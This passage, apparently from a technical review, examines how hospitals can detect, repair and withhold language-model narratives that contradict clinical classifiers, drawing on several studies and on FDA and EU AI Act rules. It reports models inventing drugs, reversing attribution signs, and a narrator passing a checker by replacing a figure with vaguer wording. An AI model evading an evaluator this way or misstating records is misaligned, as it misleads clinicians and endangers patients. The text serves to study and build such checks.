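Planted errors can be unrealistically obvious. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) tested checks that compare embeddings, which are numerical representations of a text's meaning. The checks raised no false alarms on a test set whose errors came from swapping answers between questions, but they flagged every correct answer on another set, HaluEval. The swapped answers had little to do with the source text, while 87% of the HaluEval errors were subtle changes that stayed on topic.

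The paper presents this as a contrast between synthetic and real errors, but Belikova and Rykov classify HaluEval as synthetic because its creators generated the wrong answers deliberately. So the comparison shows that crude planted errors are easy to catch, while fluent ones can be hard. Testers can make planted errors more realistic by keeping the subject and tone of the original.

Credit scoring provides an example of a realistic error that occurred naturally. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) asked a small language model to explain a 94% predicted probability of default. The narrative correctly gave the risk band as high, but it said the applicant's age, income and reason for borrowing raised the risk, when all three had lowered it. It also omitted the loan amount, which had contributed most.

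Pratama and Tseng attribute the reversals to the model's prior beliefs about credit. That does not explain the error about income, because a belief that a high income is safe would have produced the correct sign. The model may have treated every factor it named as a reason for the high-risk class, as in most of the sign errors that Van den Bulck and colleagues found. Errors of this kind leave the explanation coherent, whereas a sign reversed at random can clash with the rest of the text. Testers should therefore include reversals that make a factor appear to support the displayed class.

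Natural contradictions are not always harder to catch than planted ones. Pratama and Tseng's narrative contained three reversed factors, and a checker needed to detect only one of them to flag the text. The tester should report separate miss rates for the two kinds.

### Matching programs, entailment models and language-model judges

Rule-based matchers and language-model judges can both infer a verdict from a narrative, as in the mammography study. A third option is an entailment model, a classifier trained to predict whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. The checker turns the computed class into a sentence, such as "This patient is at high risk", and uses the model to compare it with the narrative.

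No published study appears to compare all three on the same clinical narratives. The table combines the available evidence with what their designs imply:

| | Rule-based matcher | Entailment model | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Good when the text names a class | Best on text like its training data | Copes best with varied wording, but depends on the model and prompt |
| Cost | Almost nothing per text, but someone must write the rules | Low per text, but may need labelled clinical examples | One model call per text |
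| Repeatability | Identical every time | Stable if the version is fixed | Can vary between identical calls |
| Negation | Can read "not at high risk" as "high risk" | Usually handles simple cases, less reliable with complex ones | Usually handles it, but can slip in long texts |
| Hedging | Needs a rule for each phrase | May answer "neither" | May read "unlikely" as "ruled out" |
| Implied classes | Misses any description not on its list | May lack the clinical knowledge | Can use a protocol in the prompt, but may infer too much |

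Rules can fail in unexpected ways. Nam and colleagues' program takes the last category an explanation mentions, so it would read "BI-RADS 1 rather than BI-RADS 4" as category 4. Still, rules work well for named classes and stated numbers, and they are easy to correct once someone finds a mistake.

Entailment models, by contrast, can miss contradictions that depend on local practice. "Routine observation is appropriate" contradicts "high risk" only for a reader who knows what the hospital does for high-risk patients. Training on local examples can teach a model this, but Belikova and Rykov note that task-specific training often makes a detector more accurate on similar data but harder to transfer to other models and fields.

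Two checkers with similar average accuracy can make different mistakes. Nam and colleagues' program and judge were almost equally accurate on the explanations a person had labelled, yet they disagreed on nearly 30% of the larger sample. A developer can run two types of checker on the same narratives and send the disagreements to clinicians, so that they label more of the difficult texts. The developer should not use those texts to estimate overall error rates, because they are harder than average.

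### Knowing the facts but judging badly

A judge can have the relevant medical knowledge and still make the wrong decision. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2025) tested whether six language models could tell if a short clinical description supported a statement, contradicted it or did neither, which is close to what a checker does. Separate true-or-false questions tested the models' knowledge of the facts involved.

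The models averaged 91.8% on the knowledge questions and 25% on the main task, where guessing would have scored about 33%. They also repeated their mistakes. When a model answered the same item ten times, an average of 87% of its answers were the same. Consistent answers therefore don't show that a judge is accurate, and a majority vote over several runs would often return the same error.

In one error, a model treated an unlikely diagnosis as one that had been excluded. The patient had a mild fever and pain near the kidney but no cough. The model reasoned that pneumonia was unlikely and accepted the statement that it was "ruled out", but when asked directly, it answered that pneumonia was still possible. A judge that makes this mistake could treat "deterioration is unlikely" as a firm low-risk verdict.

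In another case, a patient had fever, painful urination and a positive urine culture, but the physician blamed a pulled muscle. Some answers rejected a urinary infection because the physician had disagreed. A judge given both the narrative and the patient's data could similarly defer to a confident narrative.

The 25% figure probably exaggerates the weakness. Each of the four types of reasoning had only ten items, and all six models date from 2025 or earlier. The scoring may also have marked some reasonable answers as wrong. The paper's template counts "contradiction" as the correct answer when a statement claims that a drug works but the study had no comparison group, yet the discussion praises a model for answering "neutral" to such an item.

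The knowledge questions were easier partly because they spelled out the relevant reasoning. A developer can do the same for a judge by asking narrow questions, such as "Does the text rule out deterioration?", instead of asking whether the narrative is consistent with the record.

### Asking a judge to rate faithfulness

General quality ratings are a poor way to find contradictions. In *XAI-ARENA*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 rate explanations of classifiers' predictions from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including faithfulness. They compared the faithfulness ratings for SHAP and LIME, another attribution method, with a test called MoRF ("most relevant first"), which removes inputs in the explanation's order of importance and measures how much the classifier's output changes. If an explanation is faithful, removing its top inputs should change the output a lot.

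The ratings should therefore have risen with the MoRF results, but the correlation was −0.13. They correlated much more strongly with measures of stability, at 0.66 to 0.75. A stable method gives similar explanations for similar inputs, which an unfaithful method can also do. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues add that this correlation may arise partly because SHAP was both more stable and more highly rated than LIME.

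The judge could not test faithfulness, because it had the explanation and some context but could not run the classifier. The prompt also named the explanation method, so the ratings may partly reflect the methods' reputations. Adding a plot raised the average rating for every quality, including faithfulness, although the underlying explanation was the same.

The judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.69 with the average ratings from 48 participants, but this agreement does not solve the problem because the participants could not examine the classifier either. MoRF is only one measure of faithfulness, so a weak correlation with it doesn't prove that the judge's ratings are useless. The study did not test whether GPT-5.4 could find a reversed sign or a wrong verdict when given a specific question. A hospital would need to test that with its planted contradictions.

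### Using the same model as narrator and judge

In the test with 60 faulty narratives, GPT-4o both wrote the texts and extracted their claims, so the perfect score may not carry over to narratives worded by another model. The score also doesn't rule out that a model tends to miss the same kinds of errors when checking narratives as it tends to make when writing them.

Hedging could cause the checker to miss a contradiction. Petridis and colleagues found that language models tend to assign "possible" a higher probability than people do. If a model describes a 50% risk as "possible", the same model acting as judge may not flag a contradiction, while a nurse infers a lower risk. Choosing a judge from another company may not help, because the difference was an average over 19 models. Clinicians' labels are needed to detect these misses.

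Surprising attributions could also cause the checker to miss contradictions. A model that reverses an attribution's sign because the true direction seems implausible may also accept the reversed version when it compares the narrative with the record. An extractor that never sees the attributions is less prone to this error, because ordinary code makes the comparison.

No published study appears to have measured whether a model misses more contradictions in its own clinical narratives than another model does, but a hospital can test this with two narrating models. It plants the same types of contradiction in texts from both, then has each model judge all the texts. If each model misses more contradictions in its own texts than the other does, they probably have different blind spots, and the hospital should use one to check the other. It should also count the contradictions that both miss.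 If each model misses 10% and their errors are independent, both miss only 1%, but if they miss the same contradictions, the second judge catches nothing more.

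## Preventing, repairing and withholding contradictory narratives

A checker finds a contradiction only after a language model has written it. Developers can prevent some contradictions by limiting what the model receives and writes. The software can send faulty narratives back for correction, and it needs a rule for handling those that still fail.

### Limiting what the model can get wrong

| Method | Cost to the reader | Contradictions that remain possible |
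|---|---|---|
| Code writes the verdict sentence | The same stiff sentence every time | A different verdict implied by the rest of the text, wrong reasons |
| The model receives only the output record | No medical history or context | Reversed factors, wrong verdict, wrong certainty |
| The model may make only certain kinds of claim | Little or no physiology or advice | Any claim that breaks the rules |
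| Code fills in a fixed template | Reads like a list | Mistakes in the template or the record |

For the patient in the deterioration case, code could write: "High risk. The predicted probability of deterioration is 34% and the cut-off is 20%. Follow the high-risk protocol." If the code reads the right record, this text cannot contradict the record. But if the model then adds "this young patient is stable", the reader gets two conflicting verdicts in one paragraph. The verdict check should therefore run on the model's text alone.

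Code can also keep the meaning of the class exact by inserting a fixed sentence that contains the full definition. In *Explainable artificial intelligence for postoperative analgesia risk stratification and clinical decision support*, Wang, Jian and Wu (2026) predicted "poor analgesia" after abdominal surgery, defined as a pain score of 4 or more during activity at 24 hours or a need for extra painkillers. This definition applied to 58.4% of patients, but only 23.9% had the high pain score. A language model that turned "77% risk of poor analgesia" into "77% chance of significant pain tomorrow" would therefore change the prediction while keeping the number.

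The same system gave its language model only the output record, which contained the patient's values, the predicted probability and the contribution of each input. The language model took no part in the prediction. A model without the patient's notes has fewer facts to misquote, but it still has its general knowledge, which led models in earlier experiments to reverse surprising attributions.

The record also has to contain everything the narrative will describe. One of the four worked cases from Wang and colleagues describes a predicted risk of 52.8% as "moderate". The inputs they list do not include a cut-off or a class, so nothing in the record can confirm or refute that description. The patient would be above most of the cut-offs they consider clinically relevant, which range from 20% to 60%. They calculate each input's contribution by shuffling that input and measuring the change in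 the prediction. These contributions need not add up to the prediction, so a narrative that presented them as shares of the risk could be wrong.

One way to restrict claims is to tell the model to describe only the listed factors and to avoid verdicts, advice and forecasts. A stricter version has the model write placeholders, which code replaces with each factor's name, value and direction. The numbers will then match the record, but the model can still play down a number by writing "only slightly" in front of it.

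A fixed template can produce the explanation without a language model, as in "Lactate, respiratory rate and creatinine raised the prediction. Age lowered it." Templates also need testing, because one that wrote "raised creatinine" whenever creatinine increased the prediction would be wrong for a patient whose creatinine was normal. It would repeat the mistake for every such patient, which makes the fault easier to find but also more widespread.

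*NEURON* gives a rough idea of what plain text loses. It turned SHAP values into text and had a language model rate the result against a full narrative. The plain text scored 0.558 out of 1 overall and the narrative 0.807. For helping a reader make sense of the case, the scores were 0.270 and 0.793. These ratings came from a model, and clinicians might value the extra prose less. For a ward alert, where a wrong sentence can delay a review, a template is a sensible default until someone shows that a freer narrative improves decisions.

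### Explicit rules and invented drugs

*NEURON* combines several of these precautions. It predicts whether intensive-care patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital. In its explanations, code writes the sections on the most important factors and the patient's values. A language model then writes an overall interpretation under strict rules. It receives those sections along with medical terminology, a knowledge base of clinical thresholds and the patient's notes.

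Under the rules, a value of 1 meant that a drug had been given and 0 meant that it had not. In some runs, the small model gemma3:4b still wrote falsely that the patient was receiving dobutamine and dopamine. Doctors use these drugs to support a failing circulation, so a reader would think the patient was sicker than the record shows. The larger qwen2.5:14b was more reliable, but the researchers report that invented information remained a problem despite the rules. They suspect that the mixture of notes, clinical knowledge and attributions was too much for the small model, which is a reason to give a narrator less material.

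*NEURON* evaluated its narratives over 30 runs on fixed patient data. It measured how much of the SHAP attribution they covered and, more strictly, whether they gave the name, value and direction of each important factor. Both measures check the narratives against a list of what should appear, so a false statement about a drug outside that list would not lower the score.

Another measure, clinical plausibility, could reward a contradiction. A claim gets full marks if it matches the usual clinical direction and none if it contradicts that direction, so a narrative would lose marks for correctly reporting a surprising attribution and gain them for reversing it. A separate language model rated faithfulness and usefulness, and an assessment by clinicians is still to come.

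None of these measures compares the verdict in the narrative with the class. The model was prompted to relate its interpretation to the patient's overall risk of death, but the paper does not list the predicted probability among the inputs. If the model did not receive it, it had to work out the verdict itself.

In their methods and results, Wang and colleagues describe four worked cases but no comparison of the narratives with the record. One case shows why a comparison would be worthwhile. A 59-year-old man's pain score fell from 5 to 2 between four and eight hours after surgery, but his predicted risk was 74.9% because his average early pain was high. His pain control did turn out to be poor. A language model could easily describe him as improving and imply that he was at low risk.

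### Sending the narrative back for correction

He and Martens tested automatic repair in March 2026. Their system works in a loop:

1. An evaluator runs the rank, sign and value check against the SHAP table and lists the errors.
2. A critic turns each error into an instruction, such as the correct value or the right direction.
3. The narrator rewrites the text, with orders to leave everything else alone.
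4. The evaluator checks the new version. The loop ends when it finds no errors or reaches a set limit.

The critic is optional. Without it, the narrator receives feedback on which factor is wrong and whether the error is in its rank, sign or value, but not on how to fix it. Some versions also include a coherence agent, a model that suggests improvements to the flow of the text.

Every version started from the 100 DeepSeek-V3 narratives described earlier, including the 31 with flagged errors. The limit was three rounds, counting the check of the original text as the first, so each narrative had at most two rewrites. One language model played all the roles in each system. The table shows how many narratives still had at least one flagged error at the end:

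| Model | List of errors only | Corrections written by code | Corrections plus coherence agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 8 | 25 |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 10 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 14 | 7 | 24 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 21 | 5 | 41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 | 12 | 35 |

Claude did best when given only a list of errors. Its evaluator flagged 30 narratives at the start, 6 after one rewrite and 3 after two. Rank accuracy rose from 0.905 to 0.990, sign accuracy from 0.958 to 1.000 and value accuracy from 0.990 to 0.998. The other models' figures are harder to compare because each model did its own extraction, and their extractions from the original texts differed.

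Claude and GPT-5 could usually work out the correction from the SHAP table in the original prompt, but the other three models did better when the critic stated the correction. When the critic only listed errors, unclear feedback accounted for 10 of DeepSeek's 14 failures. Even Claude never corrected one customer's savings figure when told only that it was wrong. Having a language model summarise the corrections brought no clear benefit, so code can do the critic's job.

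Explicit corrections could also mislead. For the narrative that introduced its last factor with "most critically", the critic's instructions to the narrator were to move sentences that were already in the right place and change nothing else. The narrator returned the text unchanged, including the phrase that caused the problem.

The coherence agent did the most damage. For example, it suggested grouping the favourable factors together, which changed the order of importance that the text implied. Mistral's rank accuracy fell from 0.903 to 0.770. Errors in the order of factors are the least serious kind of contradiction, and sign accuracy still improved for three of the five models. But the agent sometimes proposed reversing a factor's direction because the true direction defied common sense, and such a reversal would be a more serious error. Narratives therefore need a full check after any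 edit for style.

### Why a corrected narrative can still be wrong

The loop removes only the errors that the evaluator can detect. This evaluator does not check the class, so a narrative whose only error is the class it states would pass the first check and never go back to the narrator.

A narrator can also pass by saying less, because the evaluator counts an unstated value as correct. Replacing a wrong respiratory rate with "fast breathing" removes the error and may be a fair repair. Replacing "14%" with "some risk" would also remove an error in the probability, but it would mislead the reader.

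Repeated checks also give the evaluator more chances to miss an error, and the loop stops at the first pass, so a single miss leaves the error in the text. Suppose the narrator never corrects a certain mistake and the evaluator has a 5% chance of missing it on each check. If the checks are independent, the chance that the text passes at least one of three is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Over ten checks, it is about 40%. He and Martens did not search for missed errors, partly because there were too many unflagged narratives to read, so their final scores could be too high.

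Other flags disappeared because the new wording was easier to extract, as in the football narrative, so some of the measured improvement came from clearer text rather than corrected facts.

More rounds bring little benefit. In a longer test with up to nine rewrites, most of the improvement came in the first two. At the end, the five systems still flagged 27 narratives between them, but 23 of those flags were extraction mistakes, so most further rewrites would have had no real error to correct.

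The quality of the first draft mattered more for some models than for others. With code-written corrections, GPT-5 reached an overall accuracy of 0.989 from the usual starting texts but only 0.955 from the worst set. Increasing the number of factors from four to eight lowered its accuracy to 0.940. A capable narrator that describes only a few factors therefore leaves less to repair. A hospital could allow one or two rewrites and then run a checker that was not used in the loop and that includes a verdict check.

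### A rule for releasing narratives

The software needs a fixed response to each result. The rule below uses the severity grades from the first section. In the rule, "template" means the short text that code generates.

| Result of the checks | What staff see | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| No contradiction | Class and narrative | The software logs the result |
| Minor: order of factors | Class and narrative | The hospital counts these errors |
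| Moderate: direction, certainty, or a value that crosses no cut-off | Class and template | The model rewrites the narrative, which appears only if it passes every check |
| Severe: verdict, action, or a value that crosses a cut-off | Class and template | A person reviews the narrative and the record |
| Unclear verdict, unreadable text or failed check | Class and template | The hospital investigates if this is common |
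| The class does not follow from the probability and cut-off | Both numbers and a warning that the class may be wrong | Technical staff investigate at once, and ward staff treat the patient as high risk meanwhile |

The class should appear as soon as the classifier produces it, and the narrative can follow. Extraction, rewriting and a second check take time, and a deteriorating patient should not have to wait for them.

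A person reviews severe contradictions because an automatic rewrite could hide their cause. A narrator that describes a high-risk patient as stable may have made a mistake, or it may have received the wrong cut-off or another patient's data. Someone responsible for the software should do the review so that the nurse can assess the patient.

Withholding a narrative disrupts staff less than asking them to review it. If the checker flags a correct narrative, staff lose a few sentences but keep the class and the template. A hospital can therefore withhold narratives on weaker evidence than it would need to interrupt someone. It should still monitor which patients lose them, because some errors affect one group more than another, as happened with women and men in the employee data. The screen should also show a notice that no explanation is available, since staff could take a blank space to mean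 there is nothing to worry about.

Nobody appears to have tested a rule like this on a ward. A hospital could first run it in the background, displaying only the class and template, and have clinicians judge the narratives it would have released.

### Keeping the class and the text together

The class, probability, cut-off and time should appear directly above the narrative. If a nurse copies the narrative into the notes, the software should copy those items too, with a statement that a language model wrote the text. Phone messages should begin with the class, because a preview may show only the first line.

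Replies to follow-up questions need the same checks before they appear. Many chat programs display a reply word by word as the model writes it, so a nurse could read "he is probably stable" before the checker has seen the whole sentence. The software should hold the reply until the check is complete, then display it with the current class beneath.

A narrative can also become contradictory while its text stays the same. If a new lactate result lowers the patient's probability from 0.34 to 0.15, a narrative explaining the high-risk class would then appear under "not high risk". The software should therefore remove the narrative from the current display whenever it recalculates the prediction. Raising the cut-off can create the same contradiction even if no measurement has changed, so each stored narrative should be stored with the versions of the classifier, cut-off, prompt and language model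 used to produce it.

The hospital should rerun its test set of clean narratives and planted contradictions before any of these changes goes live. These changes include a supplier's updates to the language model, which may alter the narratives even if the hospital has changed nothing.

For an audit, the log should contain the full output record, every draft (including rejected ones), the result of each check, any follow-up questions and exactly what appeared on the screen. If 2% of first drafts contradicted the class in January and 10% did in June, but repair brought both figures below 1%, a log of only the final narratives would not show that the narrator had become much worse.

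### The US rules

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, and these can include software. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a device. The current interpretation is in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency issued on 29 January to replace a version from earlier that month. The guidance is not legally binding, but the criteria it interprets are part of the law. To qualify for the exclusion, software must meet all four:

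1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns and signals from monitoring equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

The fourth criterion is a condition for staying outside device regulation, not a general duty to explain every result. FDA recommends that developers meet it by identifying the inputs and describing the method, its data and its validation in plain language. The output should include relevant patient information, such as missing or unexpected values. Developers should avoid overloading the reader, and some may need to test whether clinicians can use the information.

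The deterioration tool would almost certainly fail this criterion however good its narratives were, because the agency considers that someone making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the software's recommendation. The devices listed in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026), include software that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and alerts staff. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency has not clarified when a decision is time-critical, but a ward alert is hardly a borderline case. The mammography models would fail the first criterion because they analyse images.

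Faruq and Deoras give a contrasting example of software that estimates the long-term risk of cardiovascular events from blood pressure, smoking and similar information. It gives a single specific output, which fails the third criterion, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one output is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. If the same software predicted an event in the next 24 hours, it would remain under FDA oversight.

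The guidance sets no rule for contradictory narratives, so their legal effect has to be inferred. A contradiction could weaken a cardiovascular tool's case for meeting the fourth criterion, because a doctor who reads "4%, low to moderate" about the 48-year-old in the SCORE2 example cannot tell which part to rely on. Withholding the narrative should not by itself make the tool fail the criterion, provided that the inputs, the method and the patient's information remain available. A fluent narrative would not make up for their absence.

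Regulation also depends on the intended reader. Software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers counts as a device. Designing narratives for a patient portal could therefore bring a tool under device regulation even if the version for doctors was exempt.

### The EU rules

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on the suppliers and users of "high-risk" AI. A medical device that uses AI is high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it does for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Annex III of the Act also lists certain uses as high-risk, including the triage of emergency patients.

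Four of the duties bear on narratives:

- *Transparency* (Article 13): suppliers must design the system so that its users, such as hospitals, can interpret its output and use it appropriately.
- *Human oversight* (Article 14): the people in charge must be able to interpret the output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or override it.
- *Logging* (Articles 12, 19 and 26): the system must record events automatically, and suppliers and users must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months.
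- *Explanation* (Article 86): a person can ask for a clear account of the AI's role in a decision that significantly affects them. This right covers the uses in Annex III, so a tool does not fall under it merely because it is a medical device.

These articles do not mention contradictions between a class and a narrative, but a hospital would struggle to argue that staff can interpret an output correctly if the screen shows "high risk" above text describing a stable patient. The logging duty does not explicitly require suppliers to keep rejected drafts, but keeping them would help a supplier show how well its checks work. If a patient asks for an explanation under Article 86, the hospital should base it on the saved record and the clinician's own reasons, because the narrative may misstate the record and is generated without access to those reasons.

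As adopted, the Act applies the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 to medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Developers should confirm which dates are in force before planning.
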